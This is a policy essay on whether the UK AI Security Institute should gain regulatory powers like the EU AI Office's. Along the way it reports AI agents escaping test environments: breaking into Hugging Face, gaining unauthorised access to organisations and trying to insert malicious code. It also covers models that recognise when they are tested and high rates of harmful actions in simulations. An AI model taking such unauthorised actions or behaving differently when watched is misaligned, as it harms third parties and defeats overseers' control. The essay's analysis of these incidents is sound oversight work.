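For the year before enforcement began, the Office held talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls its approach in that period very cooperative. According to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

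The Office sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. In the other, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These companies had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests.

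The August requests appear to have been binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models they are built on. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 makes failure to comply punishable.

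The Commission soon had more serious incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then acknowledged that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular, which ran tests for Anthropic, had given the models real internet access instead of only a simulation.

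By October the Office had sent both companies requests about these incidents. It had first reviewed documents they disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office's power to demand access made a practical difference here, because an institute without it would have had to accept the documents or ask again.

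The Commission followed up in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November.

Formal proceedings may come next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not penalised either company.

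It also had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92, so there was still no public example of the Commission acting on a danger the Office had found through its own testing. The Office may not have been ready to do much testing. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models, and was discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Four months is also a short time to judge a new enforcement system, particularly when regulators usually have to ask questions before they can test.

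The Office has also launched a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel through which businesses that build on a model can report the model's provider. These could reveal problems that a company leaves out of its own documents, but only if people use them.

The Commission also acts on AI under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. On 2 December, it used that law to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that generate non-consensual sexual images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect the same day, so the questions are easy to mistake for enforcement of the ban. The ban is part of the AI Act and carries a higher maximum fine, 7% of turnover or €35 million.

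The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may depend on whether the Act applies to what happened. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A recital, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law, also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes both passages. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a security test inside a laboratory is this kind of work.

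The Commission can reasonably reply that, under the same recital, the exclusion does not affect a company's duties once it places the model on the market, and that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may make this argument and treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest for models that were already on sale when they broke out, or that went on sale later.

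It is much weaker for a model that a company never sells and uses only for its own research. The UK institute's directors warned about such models in their November letter. If the Court reads the research exclusion broadly, the Commission's power to demand a model's weights might not cover the most advanced model in existence until its developer decides to sell it.

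## Would regulatory powers cost an institute the cooperation its technical work needs?

The main British argument against giving the UK institute powers like the Commission's is that developers would trust it less. The fullest version appears in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper for which the think tank brought together academics, policy researchers and AI companies. Keir Starmer's government was then drafting an AI bill that, according to press reports, would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

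The paper called for the institute to have a statutory footing, operational freedom and limited political control. It opposed making the institute a regulator, arguing that this would undermine the trust it had earned through technical expertise.

They offered three models. Two of them, NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain, are measurement and standards bodies that are respected for their expertise and do not regulate. The third, the National Data Guardian, issues guidance on health and care data. It is independent of the health department by law but has no regulatory powers. Those belong to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

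The Data Guardian is the closest match to the authors' proposal, but it works alongside a regulator that can enforce the law. The UK institute has no such partner for frontier models. The authors suggested relying on existing regulators and letting ministers impose penalties at first, then perhaps creating a new regulator later.

Two of the authors worked for the Tony Blair Institute and most of the others were Oxford academics. Four of the nine outside contributors worked for AI companies: Jack Clark of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Microsoft, Rebecca Stimson of Meta and Max Fenkell of Scale AI. According to an editor's note, contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. Companies that expect an institute to test their models have an interest in keeping it from punishing them. Still, the paper reflected more than industry's wishes, since it also called for the bill to include enforcement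 powers, held by someone other than the institute.

By contrast, the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that the institute's technical knowledge makes it well placed to become the regulator.

The paper has only a few sentences on why regulating would damage trust, and the source it cites is a commentary about NIST. The wider case against giving institutes regulatory powers rests on five claims: that developers are more open with a body that cannot punish them, that researchers prefer research to casework, that neutral findings are more credible, that the science is too immature for legal decisions, and that enforcement would take up too much staff time.

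### Candour

Suppose an engineer notices shortly before a launch that a model's safety filter fails on prompts in one language. She can mention it to the UK institute's testers and perhaps get help. If those testers could also fine her employer, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve the message first, and they might advise her to answer only the questions the institute had asked.

An institute with legal powers can compel a company to hand over documents and models and to answer questions. Those powers are less useful for learning about doubts an engineer hasn't written down, or for finding a problem that nobody outside the company knows to ask about.

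Some evidence suggests that companies will agree to intrusive testing. In November 2023 Matt Clifford, who had been the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs that the companies had granted "logging-free access", so that testers' inputs would not be used in future models (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The UK had therefore obtained by consent a protection similar to one that the European Commission wrote into law in 2026.

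But that consent had limits. Clifford said the institute had not asked for full model weights because it only needed the same form of access the public would have.

The European record shows that compelling companies can produce more information than they first offer. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their security incidents, the AI Office found the documents insufficient, and both companies then answered its formal requests. Perhaps they would have volunteered more to a body that could not fine them. Neither the position paper nor the ministers' evidence to Parliament compares what the same company told a regulator with what it told a body without regulatory powers, which would be the best test of whether such powers reduce cooperation.

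The paper's proposals also weaken the argument from candour. Under them, the institute would monitor companies' compliance with binding rules and report on it publicly. It would also share information with regulators, and ministers could impose penalties based on its evidence. A company worried about a fine has little reason to speak freely to the body that supplies the evidence, even if a minister imposes the fine.

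It is more convincing to claim only that companies would volunteer less information if it could be used to penalise them. Parliament could bar the use of such information in penalty cases, except where a company had concealed a serious danger. That would protect candour whether the institute enforced the rules itself or passed its findings to another body.

### Why developers cooperate

How much cooperation an institute would lose depends on why companies cooperate now. Goodwill is one possible reason. Clifford told MPs that the companies had entered the access agreement in good faith, but added that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

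The companies also benefit, for instance from tests that, as Clifford noted, draw on the government's knowledge of extreme cyber and biological threats. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute has since found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, says in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

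A company would still benefit from expert testing if the institute gained powers, but it would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of a penalty. It might turn to private testers instead, at least for problems it did not want the government to see. Even without penalties, it has to weigh the benefit against commercial pressure. Clifford pointed out that each month of testing is a month in which consumers cannot use the model.

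A third reason for companies to cooperate is to avoid legislation. Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, came close to saying so in an exchange that appears in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023). The Lords committee asked him what would happen if companies declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. He replied that if they had broken no existing rule, their refusal would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate". On this view, an institute without regulatory powers gets more cooperation because Parliament could legislate.

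Labour's 2024 manifesto made the threat more concrete by promising binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than a year later, the government had not introduced a bill, as LabourList complained. Companies kept giving the institute models during that time, which suggests that fear of imminent legislation was not their only motive. But ministers never ruled legislation out, so the threat may still have encouraged them to cooperate.

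Pressure from another government also affected access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them; access resumed after 17 days. The institute's tests were presumably as useful to the companies during that period as before, but this did not outweigh a request from a government with far more power over the companies.

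Some developers now want legislation, which makes it less likely that they cooperate in order to prevent it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI laws that included risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A company can also have commercial reasons to support such laws. If every company has to test for a month, one that tests carefully no longer loses a month to its competitors. But a company that supports a general law may still not welcome a particular investigation.

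All three motives probably operate, in proportions that vary between companies and over time. To the extent that companies cooperate to avoid legislation, a bill would replace that motive with a legal duty to provide access. The institute could still lose anything companies had offered beyond the legal minimum. But if Parliament never legislates, the threat of legislation becomes less believable each year. The position paper conceded that companies in other sectors often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them.

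### Recruitment

One worry about giving an institute regulatory powers is that people who joined to study frontier models would leave rather than prepare legal cases. After studying at Harvard, Davies chose the UK institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Decisions like his show that people will join a research body without enforcement powers, but they don't show that people would refuse to join one that had such powers.

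Regulatory powers might instead help an institute recruit. Explaining the early hiring success, Emran Mian, then a director general at the technology department, told MPs that recruits from industry recognised that companies "should not be marking [their] own homework". People who joined for that reason might be glad to see findings become binding. Legal powers could also improve the research by giving testers the kind of access that the Commission can demand.

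Enforcement would still change researchers' jobs. A regulator can hire lawyers to run its cases, but the person who designed a disputed test may have to keep records to a legal standard, delay publication and defend the method in court. The EU AI Office was adding staff when its enforcement powers began, but that doesn't show whether it can attract the kind of researchers who work at the UK institute.

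The recruitment argument is therefore plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. It is also a clearer argument for separating research jobs from casework than for keeping the whole institute out of regulation.

### Neutral findings

People trust a measurement more readily if whoever made it has no stake in the result. An agency that has opened a case against a developer may look harder for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. Even if it doesn't, the developer can accuse it of doing so. Security experts widely cited the UK institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos, and nobody could dismiss them as an attempt to justify a fine, because the institute has no power to impose one.

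An institute without regulatory powers could be biased in a company's favour, unlike an enforcer, which could be biased against the company by the need to win a case. The institute needs the developer's permission to test the next model, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. A power to require access would reduce this dependence.

British ministers have not fully answered this second concern. The Lords committee asked Camrose how he would avoid regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. He talked about helping new companies to compete, through skills, access to computing power and public trust in AI. Those measures might stop a few large firms from dominating the market, but they would not make a tester less dependent on the firms whose models it needs.

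Enforcement can also make findings more credible, because it forces an agency to defend them. In the EU, a provider facing a fine can contest the Commission's evidence and go to court. A company that disagrees with a voluntary institute's published finding has fewer ways to get a mistake corrected.

The record so far does not test the independent statutory body that the Tony Blair Institute recommended. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the technology department. Its reputation shows that a body without enforcement powers can produce respected work, even inside a ministry, but not how much more credible an independent body would be.

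### Immature science

In 2023 the institute's officials admitted they had a lot to learn about evaluation. Mian said much of the work they had presented at Bletchley had not been peer reviewed. A year later, the position paper called conducting effective evaluations an open problem and recommended leaving technical thresholds out of primary legislation.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a law barred any model that could complete a simulated cyberattack more than 20% of the time. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts appears to exceed the limit, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so its developer could reasonably blame chance. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%, which is entirely above the limit.

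Running a test more times cannot settle which test to use. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected that British and American evaluations were not standardised. If two institutes test the same model differently and get different results, a company that loses a case based on one result will cite the other. The international network's 2026 guidance on making results comparable should help, but it does not oblige members to use the same tests.

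Test results also cannot determine how much risk the law should allow. Raconteur reports that the UK institute evaluated 22 models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts. Every model was vulnerable. A rule requiring safeguards that never fail would have banned them all, so a regulator would have to choose an acceptable failure rate and justify it.

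Models that recognise a test create a more serious problem. If an agent behaves better because it knows it is being watched, repeating the test many times will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when watched. The institute's OpenClaw experiment showed that an agent can work out who is testing it, but did not show that it then behaves differently.

This problem affects reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that refuses to help with an attack may be hiding what it can do, but one that produces working attack code has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Current evaluations are therefore better suited to showing that a model is dangerous than to certifying that it is safe. A regulator would still have to show that the danger exists outside the laboratory.

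An institute with regulatory powers would also need a remedy for the dangers it found. The Straits Times reports that the institute's directors, in their letter to Burnham, wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". If nobody knows how to make a particular model safe, an order to fix it may amount to an order not to release it. A mistaken finding would then do more harm to the developer, and a missed danger would do more harm to everyone else.

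Many legal duties don't depend on a precise test score. Parliament could require companies to open their models to testing, report serious incidents and disclose known limitations without first deciding how many successful attacks are too many. The position paper itself suggested starting with duties about procedure and transparency. The immaturity of evaluation is a good reason to avoid a fixed pass mark in legislation, but a much weaker reason to deny an institute access to models, because researchers need that access to improve the tests.

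### When the institute's own test goes wrong

If an institute both tests models and enforces rules on testing, it may have to investigate itself. In July 2026, for example, agents in the UK institute's own tests took unauthorised actions on the internet. According to GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, these included attempts to insert malicious code into real software.

A regulator might well require developers to contain their agents during tests. If the institute had been that regulator, it would have been enforcing the requirement against companies while explaining its own failure. Companies could have complained of unequal treatment if it excused itself, and few outsiders would have had reason to believe an internal investigation that found nobody at fault.

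One solution is to give another body authority to investigate the institute's tests. This would be useful even now, because an institute without enforcement powers can still cause harm. The ICO, for instance, was already looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*. However, its concern is personal data rather than the containment of AI agents.

The EU AI Office could face the same conflict if a model escaped during one of its evaluations. The objection therefore applies to any body that both runs risky tests and enforces rules on other people's tests, but not to a regulator that relies on tests by others. It would be less serious for an institute that could demand access but left penalties to another body.

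### Staff time

Enforcement takes staff away from other work, especially when companies can afford to contest every decision. If each major case occupied five of the UK institute's roughly 100 staff for a year, four simultaneous cases would occupy a fifth of its workforce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, even if the institute takes on no new regulatory duties.

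Some existing British regulators have more legal duties than they can fund. In February 2026, three of them told a parliamentary committee that they had most of the powers they needed to deal with discrimination and rights harms from AI, but lacked the resources to use them. Much of their enforcement was reactive. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35% cut.

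Mint's *AI oversight* puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million, almost four times the equality regulator's. But that money is for research, and Parliament could give the institute legal duties without increasing its budget. Those duties would then take priority over research, because a court can require a regulator to meet a legal obligation but is unlikely to require it to begin a research project.

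Negotiating voluntary access also takes staff time. Clifford described the access agreements as "hugely complex", because they had to protect commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. A standard legal right of access could replace some of this negotiation. New powers could also bring in money. The position paper argued that there was a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of testing, which many regulated sectors already have. Industry funding would need safeguards so that companies could not reduce their payments in response to an unwelcome finding.

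The workload claim is the easiest of the five to check in advance. A government proposing new powers could estimate how many investigations, hearings and appeals they would create, then fund separate staff to handle them. If it is unwilling to, the case for keeping enforcement out of the institute becomes much stronger.

### How ministers have defended the voluntary approach

British ministers and officials have mostly defended the safety institute's lack of powers as right for now. Ministers have mostly argued that legislation was premature, whereas the Tony Blair Institute's paper objected to the safety institute ever becoming a regulator.

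In November 2023 Mian told MPs that the government did not need an AI bill because it had not seen evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers to deal with AI. He said the institute should help "keep the pressure" on companies to improve their own testing. Clifford thought that existing rules covered most uses of AI and that regulators mainly needed new skills. He made an exception for frontier models, where he expected the institute to make a unique contribution. Neither man told the committee that the institute should never have regulatory powers.

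Camrose said the government had no philosophical objection to legislation, but that the evidence needed to write good rules for frontier AI did not exist anywhere in the world. He argued that voluntary testing "brings the industry with us" and would help ministers design better rules later. He expected binding requirements to become inevitable at some point. Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official who appeared with him, added that the institute could start work immediately instead of waiting for Parliament.

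Greenhalgh's argument was strong for an institute less than a month old. By late 2026, the EU had finished its AI Act and begun enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Its quicker start had given Britain three years of testing experience, but Britain could no longer cite the time it takes to pass a law as a reason not to start on one.

Labour ministers kept the research role after they took office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to security and crime. Its purpose was to build scientific evidence to help policymakers keep the country safe, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

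That October, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd described its research and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, but she didn't answer yes or no (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Regulation at the point of use does not cover a model before it goes on sale. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September 2026, points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of a dangerous one. The institute can test systems before release, but only if the developer agrees.

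Ministers have since defended that agreement by pointing to the access it provides. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had the same, ITPro reports. The next month, after a newspaper reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with the company. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier, according to the spokesperson in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

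Although access was voluntary, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if that became the better way to protect the public. Such a law would give the institute the power to require access, and Parliament could pass it without making the institute's researchers issue fines.

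## Can an institute without powers make developers act on its findings?

A developer worried about what the UK institute might find can withhold a model, hand it over only after launch, or leave too little time to test it properly. If the institute still finds a serious problem, the developer can release the model anyway. Supporters of regulatory powers object most to this, because the institute's testers may understand the model's dangers better than anyone else outside the company but have no say in its release.

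Other outside testers have similar problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. Even the EU's code of practice calls only for "appropriate" access and doesn't specify what that means.

### The access promised at Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, then prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He didn't say which models this covered, how long before release the tests would happen, or which government would run them.

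The two sides soon disagreed about what the promise required. In February 2024 China Daily relayed a Financial Times report in which unnamed sources close to the companies said no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests. They also urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, its chair, replied that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that the institute was putting this into practice.

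Politico then reported that most of the companies had not kept the promise. According to a summary in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the institute before deployment, and only London-based Google DeepMind had.

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Michelle Donelan whether the institute had received the companies' new models and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the choice of models was commercially sensitive and that "where risks are found, we expect relevant action to be taken" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). That spring, the AI Security Institute said it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Its account is compatible with the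 press report, since one tested model is about what we would expect if one company had cooperated.

Clark's committee tried again in May. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and state whether developers had changed anything or declined to. It also asked ministers to name any company that had refused access. The government published its response on 10 January 2025. Whittaker's *Governance of AI* reports that the government said many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive and could not be published.

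By then access had improved. Anthropic had let the AI Security Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 release, and in November the institute named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. It had evaluated 16 models in its first year, some of which were already publicly available.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can fairly attribute the early refusals to the institute's newness. It was five months old when Donelan answered Clark, and companies began to cooperate more without any new law. But the institute still wanted to work with more companies, and Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the legislation then promised would make this easier.

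### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute was about timing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks and to say whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document it usually publishes on safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) in early April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was coming. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said there was no card yet because the release was "experimental" and meant to gather feedback, and that the card would follow at the full launch. But Google had opened the model to all its free users a few days earlier.

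The card appeared on 16 April. An update on 28 April added details of the tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Technical reports that Google published between then and June didn't name them either, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

On 29 August, in an open letter published by PauseAI UK (2025), 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester and give the dates of the tests. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a company spokesperson replied that Google was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent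 "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI".

Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March release. The institute therefore checked the model too late to influence the version the public first used.

The Seoul text, as both outlets describe it, required Google to disclose the institute's role but did not clearly require the company to supply the model early. Much of the argument was therefore about whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment, and under a voluntary promise Google could choose its own definition. A statute would define deployment, and a court could decide whether the company had complied.

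Google seems to have been more forthcoming with its next major model, Gemini 3. A parliamentary question that ministers answered in January 2026 presupposed that the institute had received the model before deployment.

### Anthropic's Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. According to the Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it had not given the institute the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reports or with Google's own account of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

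It isn't clear who made the decision. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the American administration's request, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the same report, notes that nobody had confirmed this. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later presented the request as the cause. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, though it had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. It gave the institute no explanation either, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by NDTV Profit in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

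The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though the US government had restricted that model too. Weeks before the new launch, the institute had reported the 19 unauthorised actions in its July cyber tests, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for this, though the timing might suggest it. TNW reports that the institute had also caught OpenAI's agents misbehaving, and OpenAI still supplied GPT-6 Astra before release.

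Ministers regained access in October after the White House dropped a wider request that developers withhold new models. The episode still shows that a voluntary institute can lose access to a leading model with no explanation and no way to appeal.

### What developers fixed

When developers do cooperate, the institute can influence a model while its makers are still working on it. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, including configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic drew on their findings when it changed its defences.

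This was much deeper access than the institute had in its first months. OpenAI gave a similar account of its own safeguards, and Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that both companies had worked with the British and American institutes. Neither institute could order a repair, so the companies must have judged these repairs worth making.

Anthropic also responded to the institute's findings on Mythos 5 by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring. It accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed to the unauthorised actions. In Anthropic's own later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though the company warned that this test does not predict real-world behaviour. The institute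 could not check the improvement before launch because it didn't have the model.

These examples show that developers sometimes act on the findings of an institute without powers. But the examples come largely from the companies' own accounts, and companies have little reason to publicise advice they reject. The changes were also fairly easy for a company to accept, since a stronger filter makes a product safer to sell and better containment protects the company from another embarrassing incident. None of these accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a launch because the institute objected, which would be a much harder test of its influence.

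### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for approval powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, concluded in May 2024 that the voluntary system could not provide adequate assurance. Its paper *Safety first?* (2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation, and with experts on safety in sectors such as pharmaceuticals.

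Some of the organisation's criticism applies to evaluation under any legal arrangement. Developers can train a model on the test questions, or choose tests on which it does well. A small change to a product can also alter its behaviour unpredictably and override safeguards, so a good result for one version may be weak evidence of how the version that reaches customers will behave. The organisation warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the institute examines one model and the public gets another.

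Its most basic objection was that testing a model in isolation cannot establish whether it is safe. A model that gives slightly unreliable medical answers might do little harm as a revision aid for students but a great deal in a hospital. Safety depends on who uses the product, what they use it for, and how they respond to it. The organisation therefore wanted the institute to work with sector regulators to develop tests for finished products, and the government to give those regulators enough money and authority to use the tests.

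In its view, the voluntary framework made these problems worse. At the time, developers usually let the institute send prompts to a model but not inspect the training data. Without that data, testers would struggle to tell whether their prompts might have missed dangerous abilities. Several evaluators also said that current testing practices served companies better than the public, because companies prefer to measure performance and failures that could damage their reputation.

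The organisation asked Parliament to create two powers. The first would compel companies to give the institute and sector regulators their models, training data and documentation. The second would let those bodies block unsafe releases and remove unsafe products from the market. The organisation compared the existing system to one in which a drug company sets the standards for its own medicines and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful" with approval powers in statute.

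That conclusion goes too far, because the repairs Anthropic and OpenAI described were meaningful even though neither institute could have blocked a release. The access argument is more persuasive. A legal right to access the released version would directly address bait-and-switch, and a right to the training data would let testers look for dangers they might miss by prompting the model.

The power to block a model is harder to justify from the same premises. If a model's safety depends on how people use it, the institute cannot determine whether it is safe before anyone has built a product with it. A hospital regulator could assess a diagnostic tool, but a general chatbot has thousands of uses and no single sector regulator. A specialist body could more plausibly decide from the model alone whether to block it when the danger depends less on the product, as with help making a biological weapon.

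The law had changed little by October 2026, when the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would consider stronger protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's UK policy work, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

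### ControlAI's licensing plan

In 2025 ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposed that developers should need permission before training a model, which went further than the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for a power to stop finished models. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would make the UK institute itself the regulator, whereas the Commons committee proposed a separate body in November 2026.

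The plan has three licences:

| Licence | Who would need it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres running above 10^17 operations per second | Tracking hardware and checking who the customers are |
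| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Continued compliance, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capability |

ControlAI's plan has the same training threshold as the EU. A company that passes it in the EU takes on extra duties but can keep training, while under ControlAI's plan it would have to stop and wait for a licence.

The threshold for a compute licence, 10^17 operations per second, is much lower than it looks. A leading AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a data centre with about a hundred chips would need a licence. Running at the threshold, it would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to perform the 10^25 operations that require a training licence. The threshold would cover developers who split a large training run between several sites, but also many modest facilities that could not train a frontier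 model in any useful time.

An AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a model or application to be shut down. The regulator would also ban any system, including those below the thresholds, from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping its designated environment, or improving or developing other AI systems. A developer could not build or deploy a model without a robust safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the model's dangerous capabilities are under control.

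The ban on AI systems that improve others would be the most disruptive. Anthropic reports that Claude already led about a quarter of its research work in August 2026. Read literally, the ban would put Anthropic in breach as soon as it took effect, so the regulator would have to halt common research practices or find a narrower reading. ControlAI would presumably welcome a halt, since it regards such research as a possible route to human extinction. A government that doubts that risk would see severe disruption with little benefit.

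In its January 2025 response to MPs, the government said that a statutory footing would strengthen the institute's role in leading voluntary collaboration with developers. ControlAI's statement that ministers had already promised to move the institute "from advisory to statutory body" is accurate about its legal form, but suggests a stronger change than the government intended.

### Foreign developers, scarce staff and capture

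Most of the companies that either plan would regulate are American. A British training licence could bind a company that trains in Britain, but ControlAI doesn't explain how it would bind one that trains in Texas. With a shutdown order, the board could make a company withdraw its model from British customers, but the company could keep running it everywhere else. If the company had published the model's weights, people who had already downloaded them could keep using them.

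The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of operating in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. This would probably work with a company that earned a lot there. But Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, so a condition on British sales might not have applied to it. Fable 5.1, the generally available version, runs on the same underlying model, and a well-drafted law could have required access to that model. Testers would still have needed a right to the version without Fable's public safeguards.

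When a reporter asked how long the restored access would last, Narayan conceded that a country using technology from elsewhere has to be realistic about whether any arrangement will last, NDTV Profit reports. Britain's dependence on foreign technology limits what a British law could achieve, but it affects a voluntary agreement at least as much, because a company can end the agreement without giving up any British customers.

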